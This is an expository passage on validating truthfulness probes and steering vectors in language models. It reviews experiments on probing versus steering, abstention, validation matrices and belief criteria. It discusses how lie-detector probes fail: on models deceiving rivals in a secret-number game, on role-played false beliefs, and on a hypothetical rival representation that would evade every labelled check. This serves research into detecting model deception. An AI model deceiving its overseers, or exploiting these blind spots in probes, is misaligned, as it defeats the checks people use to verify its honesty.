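Suppose a model has only two activations. The average true statement exceeds the average false one by 1 in both, so Δμ is (1, 1). Within each class, the first activation has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 4, and they vary independently. The discriminant divides each part of the mean difference by its variance, which gives (1, 0.25). It relies mainly on the first activation because the second is noisier. The cosine between the two directions is

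(1 × 1 + 1 × 0.25) / (√2 × √1.0625) ≈ 0.86

which corresponds to an angle of about 31 degrees.

The formula (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ, where I is the identity matrix, gives a family of directions between these two. In this example it divides the two parts of the mean difference by 1 + λ and 4 + λ. When λ is 0, the result is the discriminant. As λ grows, the variances matter less and the direction approaches the mean difference. The table assumes that activations are normally distributed and that the model's answer responds only to the part of a push along the mean difference. The effect of a push of fixed length is therefore proportional to the cosine of the angle between the push and the mean difference.

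| λ | Direction | AUROC as a probe | Steering effect, relative to the mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0.25) | 0.785 | 0.86 |
| 2.5 | (1, 0.54) | 0.770 | 0.96 |
| 25 | (1, 0.90) | 0.743 | 1.00 |
| No limit | (1, 1) | 0.736 | 1 |

Every direction in the table comes from the same difference between true and false statements, but the one that works best as a probe works worst for steering. A low cosine similarity between a probe and a steering vector therefore doesn't necessarily mean they represent different features.

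The same caution applies to comparisons between probes. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on several kinds of truth and falsehood, including definitions, facts, fiction and ethics, and tested each probe on the other kinds. The ordinary cosine between two probes explained 56% of the variation in how well they transferred. A cosine weighted towards the directions along which the test data vary explained 98%. The model's activations had 8,192 dimensions, but the data varied mainly along fewer than 100 of them, so differences between probes in the other dimensions had little effect on how they ranked the statements.

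### Probing and steering in three models

Sadeghi and Becker measured the gap between probing and steering in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They used TruthfulQA answers to study truthfulness and Yelp reviews to study sentiment. For each model and concept, they computed 14 directions from the family above. One was the mean difference itself, and the others used values of λ from 0.001τ to 1,000τ, where τ is the average variance of an activation within a class.

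Every direction was scored both as a probe and as a steering vector. For truthfulness, the steering score was the increase in the log-probability of the true answer relative to the most likely false one. Directions were compared at strengths that produced equal side effects, measured on 200 unrelated Wikipedia sentences.

Probing worked best when λ was close to τ, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. Steering worked best when λ was 10 to 316 times τ, which makes the direction much closer to the mean difference. On truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ had 21% to 64% of the mean difference's steering effect.

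The researchers repeated the comparison at ten layers, which gave 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. In 59 of them, the best steering directions lay closer to the mean difference than the best probes did, though the two ranges overlapped in four of these cases. The exception was truthfulness at an early layer of Llama, where the mean difference did not steer at all. The separation also held when the probe and the steering test used matching texts. For sentiment, an intermediate direction steered 27% to 56% better than the mean difference, but with matching texts this advantage disappeared in two models and shrank in the third.

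Geometry accounts for much of the separation. If only the part of a push along the mean difference affects the answers, then

relative steering effect ≈ (relative strength of the push) × cosine

where the strength is whatever produces the agreed side effect. For truthfulness in Llama, this predicted 74% of the mean difference's effect at λ = 10τ, and the measured figure was also 74%. At λ = τ it predicted 38% and the measured figure was 21%. The formula was less accurate for Gemma, but it predicted where steering would work best in all six combinations of model and concept. It doesn't assume that the probe and the steering vector represent different concepts.

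Gemma is the most extreme case. Its mean difference for truthfulness had an AUROC of only 0.596, barely better than chance, but steered about as strongly as Qwen's. An experimenter who used that direction for both probing and steering would have steered successfully with a nearly useless probe. Successful steering along one direction is therefore weak evidence that a probe along it, or along a related direction, is accurate.

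These results are limited because Sadeghi and Becker computed their directions from a formula instead of training probes in the usual way. They also tested truthfulness on the same dataset they used to compute the directions. Even if steering raises the true answer's relative probability, it may not change which answer the model gives.

They also carried directions from one model to another, using a linear map fitted to the two models' activations on neutral text. The transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the target model's own above-chance AUROC. The transferred mean differences kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect. In 11 of 12 cases, this was a smaller share than the probes kept. But the 12 cases involve only three models, the two percentages measure different things, and the maps fitted the test texts poorly. In two cases, a sentiment direction carried into Gemma was no closer to Gemma's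 own mean difference than a direction computed from shuffled labels, but it still had about 70% of the steering effect of Gemma's own mean difference. This is another sign that vectors pointing in different directions can have similar steering effects.

### Steering towards "I don't know"

In another experiment, Sadeghi and Becker tried to make the models reply "I don't know" to questions they couldn't answer. They asked 4,000 factual questions from the PopQA dataset, such as who directed a certain film, and allowed that reply. Each model gave its most likely answer and five random samples. If none of the six answers was correct, the researchers called the most likely answer confident when at least four samples repeated it and uncertain when at most two did. They then steered the models' activations from the average for questions with at least one correct answer towards the average for questions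 with none.

The table shows the resulting increase in the share of questions on which the model abstained, in percentage points:

| Questions and direction | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain errors, steered towards "unknown" | 44 | 30 | 18 |
| Confident errors, steered towards "unknown" | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Correct answers, steered towards "unknown" | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Uncertain errors, steered in a random direction | 7 | 9 | 1 |

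The random pushes had the same side effect, so general disruption explains only a small part of the change. But the models kept nearly all of their confident errors, the ones an experimenter would most want to detect. Steering also rarely produced the right answer. When at least one sample was correct, steering corrected a wrong first answer in 11%, 3% and 3% of cases, compared with 6%, 6% and 9% for random pushes. The researchers think these answers were nearly tied to begin with and that the push did not retrieve the fact.

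Steering may have succeeded on uncertain errors by increasing a general tendency to say "I don't know" rather than by activating an internal record of what the model did not know. Each model had already declined to answer between 68% and 92% of the questions in its "unknown" group, so the direction mainly separated questions the model would decline from questions it would answer correctly. Testing a direction computed from wrong answers alone might have helped to distinguish these explanations, but Sadeghi and Becker did not do this.

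### When steering fails

Failed steering is also weak evidence against a probe if good probes can steer badly. Ying and colleagues found general directions, which separated true from false statements in all their domains, and specific directions, which did so in only one. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering along most of the specific directions slightly favoured correct answers to factual questions, while steering along the general direction slightly favoured incorrect ones. The researchers suggest that the general direction mixed factual truth with whether the model was flattering the user, so it was useful for detection but not for steering.

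Jayabahu reports a similar gap for the secret-number game. A probe trained on both allies and rivals could read the number perfectly, but small pushes along its direction did not get a model that always deceived rivals to tell them the truth. The test's design may partly explain this. Because the rate of truth-telling to rivals started at 0%, the experiment could detect only an increase in that rate, and the pushes were at most 8.6% of the typical length of the activations. Steering towards "the number is 1" also helps on some trials and harms on others, which can hide an effect in the average.

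Whether steering works also depends on the type of behaviour. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models (2026)* reports that one direction reliably controlled whether a model began its reply with a refusal, but found no comparable direction for correctness. Steering towards correctness had similar effects to steering away from it. The effects depended on the size of the push, and only a few borderline answers changed. The paper's explanation is that a model can always refuse, but a correct answer requires a particular fact that no single direction can supply.

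### The controls a steering result needs

A steering experiment can exclude more explanations if it includes suitable controls:

| Control | Explanation it tests | Expected result if the direction stands for truth |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions | Any push changes the answers | Much smaller effects |
| Equal side effects | One direction disrupts the model more than another | The difference between directions remains |
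| A push in the opposite direction | Only the size of the push matters | The opposite change in the answers |
| A reversed question, such as "Is this statement false?" | The push favours "yes" or "true" | "No" becomes more probable |
| Rival-feature directions | The effect comes from likelihood, an opinion or a persona | Smaller effects where truth and the rival differ |
| New statements, labels and prompts | The effect depends on inputs shared with the probe | A similar effect |

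Sadeghi and Becker point out that disruption on the task may still differ when side effects on neutral text are equal. It would be sensible to also measure side effects on questions like those in the test.

Steering also needs to be tested in more than one context, because its effects may change between them. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a direction in Gemma 3 that separated factual from non-factual answers. They had included prompts asking for the opposite of the truth, so that the direction would not just follow the answer the model was supposed to give. After a conversation in which the model appeared to discuss its own consciousness, the factual answers to questions on that subject moved to the non-factual side, while answers about basic science mostly stayed where they were. They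 think the model may have been adopting a role. They also found that steering along a single direction could have very different effects at different points in a conversation.

Directions for rival features are the most useful of these controls and the hardest to obtain. An experimenter can generate a random direction instantly. They can find a direction for likelihood using text and the probabilities the model assigns to it, but finding one for human belief requires labelled statements that people get wrong.

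## Tests on which truth and its rivals give different answers

Agreement among methods is weak evidence that they track truth if they would also agree by tracking a rival feature. Experimenters can strengthen this evidence by naming the rivals, choosing questions on which truth and each rival give different answers, and checking which one the methods' answers match. This approach applies Schupbach's account.

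### Items that separate truth from a rival

Suppose that a character called Alice comments on each statement before a method classifies it. A method would give these verdicts if it perfectly tracked one of four features:

| Statement and comment | Truth | Alice's opinion | Common belief | Word association |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Cats are mammals." Alice agrees. | True | True | True | True |
| "Cats are mammals." Alice disagrees. | True | False | True | True |
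| "Bats are blind." Alice disagrees. | False | False | True | True |
| "Cats are not mammals." Alice disagrees. | False | False | False | True |

If a method accepts "Cats are mammals" when Alice agrees, it could be tracking truth, Alice's opinion, common belief or word association. If it also accepts the statement when she disagrees, it is probably not tracking her opinion. "Bats are blind" is false but widely believed, so a method that tracks truth should reject it and one that tracks common belief should accept it. A method that tracks truth should also reject "Cats are not mammals", which a method that tracks word association might accept because "cats" and "mammals" still appear together.

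A few items on which Alice is wrong can be more informative than thousands on which she is right. Suppose a method tracks either the truth or Alice's opinion, and matches the one it tracks on 80% of items, with independent errors. When Alice is right, the method's verdict has a likelihood ratio of 1 between the two hypotheses. When she is wrong, a correct verdict favours truth by a factor of 0.8/0.2, or 4, and an incorrect one favours her opinion by the same factor. Eight correct verdicts on ten items where she is wrong therefore favour truth by a factor of 4⁸/4², or 4,096.

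Alice should not be wrong about everything, though. If she were, sorting the statements by truth and by her opinion would produce the same two groups, and CCS doesn't identify which group is the true one. The experimenter can avoid this by making her right about half the time, or by using other questions to choose the sign of CCS.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) applies this idea to probes that failed to detect false statements from models playing characters with false views. It identifies three rivals that the probes could have learned in training instead of truth: how likely the text is, what the character believes, and whether the model is complying with its instructions. For each rival, the researchers built a dataset on which it tends to give the opposite answer from truth. In one, the model plays Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13 but may or may not say so. A probe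 that tracks Nora's belief would accept 13 and reject 42. Because the prompt does not tell the model to express the belief, this result would not be due to the probe tracking compliance with instructions.

### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Psychologists have a similar problem with tests of personality and intelligence, which they can't check against the trait itself. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, argued that a test needs both convergent validity, meaning that it agrees with different measures of the same thing, and discriminant validity, meaning that it does not correlate with things it isn't meant to measure.

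Their classic example of a test without discriminant validity is a test of social intelligence that R. L. Thorndike studied in 1936. Three of its subtests correlated with one another at 0.23 to 0.31, but with subtests of general mental alertness at 0.29 to 0.48, so there was little reason to think they measured a separate ability.

To examine both kinds of validity together, an experimenter measures at least two traits with at least two methods each, and tabulates the correlations between all the measures. This table is the multitrait-multimethod matrix. Campbell and Fiske set four requirements:

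1. Measures of the same trait by different methods correlate substantially.
2. Those correlations are higher than the ones between measures that share neither trait nor method.
3. They are also higher than the correlations between different traits measured by the same method.
4. The traits show the same pattern of correlations with one another whichever methods measure them.

For elicitation methods, the traits could be truth and Alice's opinion. The experimenter gives Alice a random opinion about each statement, so that the two traits are unrelated. The experimenter then measures both traits with CCS, a supervised probe, and direct questions to the model. For truth, the CCS contrast pairs and the direct question use "Are cats mammals?", and the probe trains on labels for truth. For Alice's opinion, the question becomes "Does Alice think that cats are mammals?", and the probe trains on labels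 for what she thinks.

The numbers in the next two tables are invented. They are correlations between the scores that the methods give to a set of statements. Here the methods pass:

| | Truth, CCS | Truth, probe | Truth, answer | Opinion, CCS | Opinion, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth, probe | 0.65 | | | | |
| Truth, answer | 0.58 | 0.73 | | | |
| Opinion, CCS | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.16 | | |
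| Opinion, probe | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.73 | |
| Opinion, answer | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.73 | 0.82 |

The three measures of truth correlate with one another at 0.58 to 0.73. No measure of truth correlates with a measure of opinion above 0.32, even when the same method produced both. The methods therefore meet the first three requirements. Testing the fourth requires at least three traits, because two traits have only one relationship between them.

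In this invented matrix, the methods fail:

| | Truth, CCS | Truth, probe | Truth, answer | Opinion, CCS | Opinion, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth, probe | 0.74 | | | | |
| Truth, answer | 0.82 | 0.74 | | | |
| Opinion, CCS | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.73 | | |
| Opinion, probe | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.73 | |
| Opinion, answer | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.82 |

The three methods' scores for truth agree more closely in the second matrix than in the first, correlating at 0.74 to 0.82, but all three methods are mostly following Alice's opinion. CCS and the probe correlate at 0.74 when both are meant to measure truth, and at 0.82 when CCS is meant to measure truth and the probe is meant to measure Alice's opinion. Someone who saw only the three correlations between truth scores would prefer these methods to the ones that passed. The invented numbers assume that the truth scores correlate with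 the correct answers at 0.7 to 0.9 in the first matrix and at only 0.1 to 0.2 in the second. An experimenter without labels for these statements could not see that difference directly, but could still compute both matrices.

The comparison remains useful when the methods are not fully independent. Something they share, such as a tendency to favour plausible-sounding statements, may raise all the correlations between them, but a measure of truth should still correlate more with other measures of truth than with measures of opinion. Campbell and Fiske call this relative validity and suggest it may be the most we can hope for in practice. They also treat reliability and validity as ends of a scale, with agreement between very similar methods as evidence of reliability and agreement between very different ones as evidence of validity. CCS and PCA are similar methods, so their agreement is mostly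 evidence of reliability.

The requirements for discrimination are usually harder to meet than the requirement for convergence. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) applied the first three requirements to the personality traits of language models simulating users. Of 360 tests, 99% met the requirement for convergence, but only 79% and 71% met the two requirements for discrimination.

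### What happened when researchers checked AI benchmarks

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, adapted the matrix to 56 benchmarks, which are sets of test questions with a scoring rule. They ran 53 models on each benchmark and compared the resulting rankings. If two benchmarks both measure reasoning, their rankings should be similar to each other and less similar to the ranking from a benchmark that measures something else.

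Benchmarks for the same safety concept, such as bias, often ranked the models quite differently. Benchmarks for reasoning and knowledge agreed across the two concepts about as well as within each one. In a regression on shared score format and shared concept, sharing a format had about twice the effect of sharing a concept on how strongly two benchmarks correlated (0.275 compared with 0.138).

BBQ is a benchmark meant to measure social bias, but its accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. In a typical item, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and has to answer who is strong. The right answer is that it can't tell from the text. A model might choose John because it is biased or because it reasons poorly.

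Benchmarks for some different concepts did give different results. Models that scored well at refusing harmful requests tended to score badly on tests that penalize refusing harmless ones, as the designers of those tests had intended. Desai and colleagues caution that many correlations may reflect a single dominant factor of general ability, whose effect they did not remove. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the abilities researchers extract from benchmark scores are often proxies for model size. Benchmark scores can therefore agree because larger models do better on all the benchmarks.

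### Tests that need no answers to the target questions

The experimenter still needs something to vary when nobody knows the right answers. Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, borrow an approach from economists who use surveys to estimate the value of goods that have no market price. These economists check whether answers change with the things that should affect them. For example, a household should be willing to pay at least as much for a policy that includes everything another policy does and more.

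Alexander and Kling had six models advise a household on whether to vote for cleaner water at various levels of tax. They estimated the policy's value from the votes in two ways, and both estimates gave broadly the same results on their tests. Alexander and Kling call this "a weak test of convergent validity" because both estimates used the same raw data. Changing the question was more informative, because Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended a "yes" vote at $3,000 a year every time but gave median answers of $575 to $1,650 when asked for the most the household should pay. CCS and PCA also use the same data as each other, so rewording the prompts or reading another layer would be a better test than adding a third algorithm.

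The main options for elicitation methods need different kinds of knowledge:

| Test | What the experimenter must know | Rivals that can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Insert a random opinion | Which opinion went into each prompt | Features that the opinion does not affect, such as common belief |
| Paraphrase the statement | Which wordings mean the same thing | Any feature that depends only on meaning |
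| Negate the statement | Which statements contradict each other | Any consistent point of view |
| Train where truth and a rival differ | Correct answers to some questions on which they differ | Rivals that match truth on those questions too |

Farquhar and colleagues offer their prompts with inserted opinions as a sanity check for future methods. An experimenter can run each question twice, once with Alice agreeing and once with her disagreeing. If the verdict changes on 30 out of 100 questions while the model's own view stays the same, the method is wrong on one version of each of those 30. But if the prompt describes Alice as an expert, an unsure model could reasonably move towards her view, and a perfect method would report the change, so it is safer to attribute the opinion to someone who could not know the answer.

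Failing the test also doesn't prove that a method follows opinions in ordinary prompts, because inserting an opinion makes that opinion more salient. The test is better for comparing methods. If CCS follows Alice's opinion and a supervised probe doesn't, their agreement on prompts without her opinion deserves more weight than agreement between two methods that both follow it.

Paraphrase and negation tests can be used without knowing the facts about the subject. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a method should not accept both "The number is even" and "The number is odd". These tests can rule out a whole class of unnamed rivals, such as all features that ignore the word "not", but they can't rule out a coherent set of false opinions.

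Training a probe on examples where the candidate labels differ, as in Jayabahu's mixed fitting, addresses a named rival more directly but needs labels. The method also requires care about what those labels mean. Some researchers train probes to distinguish honest instructions from deceptive ones, but Jayabahu found that such probes did not consistently rank the model's actual lies in the secret-number game. Jayabahu also recommends varying which word or symbol stands for each answer, since a probe might otherwise learn the word or symbol itself.

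People once accepted many claims that are now known to be false, and *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) used statements of this kind. These statements can show that a probe does not track what people believed in a past era. But their labels come from what informed people believe today, so a probe that tracks present-day expert belief would get every one right.

### Four criteria for a belief

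A different way to exclude rivals is to list what a representation must do to count as a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right on questions where we expect the model to have true beliefs and know the answers ourselves.
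- **Coherence:** it gives consistent results for paraphrases, negations and logical combinations of statements.
- **Uniformity:** the same way of reading it works across subjects, for example on both cities and numbers.
- **Use:** the model relies on it, as it would on a belief, to decide what to write.

For example, a model might recommend an umbrella over a newspaper to someone about to go out in the rain. If an experimenter pushes the model's representation of "Umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and the model then recommends the newspaper, this is evidence that it was using that representation.

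Herrmann and Levinstein argue that neither accuracy nor coherence is enough on its own, since a feature such as being true and easy to verify online can satisfy either. They require uniformity partly for practical reasons, because a representation that differed for every subject would help little with new questions. Truth directions for ordinary and negated statements sometimes differ, which they regard as weak evidence against uniformity.

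Several insufficient criteria can be sufficient together if every rival fails at least one of them. Many rivals do:

| Feature | Criterion that would exclude it |
|---|---|
| Association between words, ignoring "not" | Coherence |
| Truth in a fictional world | Accuracy |
| A cue found only in comparisons of numbers | Uniformity |
| A correlate of truth that later layers ignore | Use |
| What informed people believe | Possibly none |

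Like the human simulator, a representation of informed human belief would match every label people can supply, and it could meet the other three criteria too. Herrmann and Levinstein say that a representation meeting all four criteria would let us check a model's honesty where we don't know the truth. That seems too optimistic unless something else rules out that the representation tracks human belief.

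Experimenters might get a stricter test of use by choosing tasks where success depends on the facts and not on what people think, such as writing a program that has to run. Steering towards falsehood should then make the model less successful if the direction represents what the model takes to be true, but should have little effect if it represents only what people believe. This still requires tasks where people's beliefs are wrong and the experimenter can measure success.

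If no representation meets the criteria reasonably well, Herrmann and Levinstein think it would not be very helpful to say that the model has beliefs. Campbell and Fiske similarly warn that when two measures of a trait fail to converge, the trait may not be a single thing.

### How many features resemble truth?

The main objection to all these tests is that each excludes only the rivals it was designed for. Campbell and Fiske accepted this in 1959. An experimenter can show that a measure of trait A overlaps little with measures of B and C, but "no dependable generalization beyond B and C can be made". In their example, a test of social poise might be easy to distinguish from a test of aesthetic interests and still turn out to measure leadership.

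The objection is less serious if the list of rivals is short. Burns has argued that a model will consistently represent only a few truth-like features, such as its own beliefs and what a person would say, because others, such as whether Bill Gates would accept a statement, are rarely useful to compute. Researchers could then search for every feature that behaves consistently under negation, and would need only a little more information to pick out the model's own belief. Burns suggests doing this without labels, by using questions too hard for people. On these, a feature for human opinion should give "true" and "false" about equal probability, while the feature for the model's belief should strongly favor one.

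Farquhar and colleagues disagree about how many such features there are. A model trained on the internet benefits from representing superstitions and the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people, and all of these may be consistent under negation. In a companion post to their paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues add that some of these features may appear only under particular prompts, so a search might never find them all. It might also miss the model's own belief. Burns's test for human opinion would not exclude all the rival features, because a capable model could simulate another capable AI that is just as confident.

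Experiments have not settled whether models have many truth-like features. Roger's twenty perpendicular probes could reflect many such features or one feature that affects many directions. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, a probe that separated falsehoods people of an era believed from ones they did not was nearly perpendicular to the truth probe. This suggests at least one distinct feature for what people find believable, but it does not show that there are many. Farquhar and colleagues looked for cases where CCS clearly found another group's beliefs, using claims that linked a political stance to mistaken beliefs, but found only inconsistent and inaccurate probes. Most of them remained 90% to 95% confident in their hypothesis, partly because the results were messy and the model may have been too weak, but one was 75% confident.

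The number of rivals may matter less than this dispute suggests. Suppose there are 1,023 rivals, each unrelated to truth, and an experimenter has 20 labelled questions. Each rival would have about a one-in-a-million chance of matching the truth on all 20, so there is about a 0.1% chance that any of them would. Labelled questions can therefore rule out thousands of rivals if those rivals differ from truth on questions that people can check, but no number of labelled questions can rule out a rival that never does.

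### A rival that differs only where nobody can check

Farquhar and colleagues describe a rival of this kind. An advanced AI might represent an agent almost identical to itself that is wrong only about the point in question. They note that imagining what would follow if one were wrong is an important part of reasoning, so the example is less contrived than it may sound. A probe that tracked this imagined agent would match the truth on every labelled question. It would also be coherent, work across subjects and be unaffected by Alice's opinion.

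When an experimenter rules out other rivals by adding questions or methods, truth becomes more probable, but the odds between truth and this rival stay the same.

The experimenter would need evidence other than the verdicts to change those odds. It might show that models represent truth more simply than they represent an imagined agent's errors, or that training makes a probe unlikely to find such an agent. Farquhar and colleagues say they would become much more optimistic if someone demonstrated mechanistically that a model encodes its own knowledge differently from knowledge it simulates. They find such a difference moderately plausible, but they tried and failed to think of a way to search for it.
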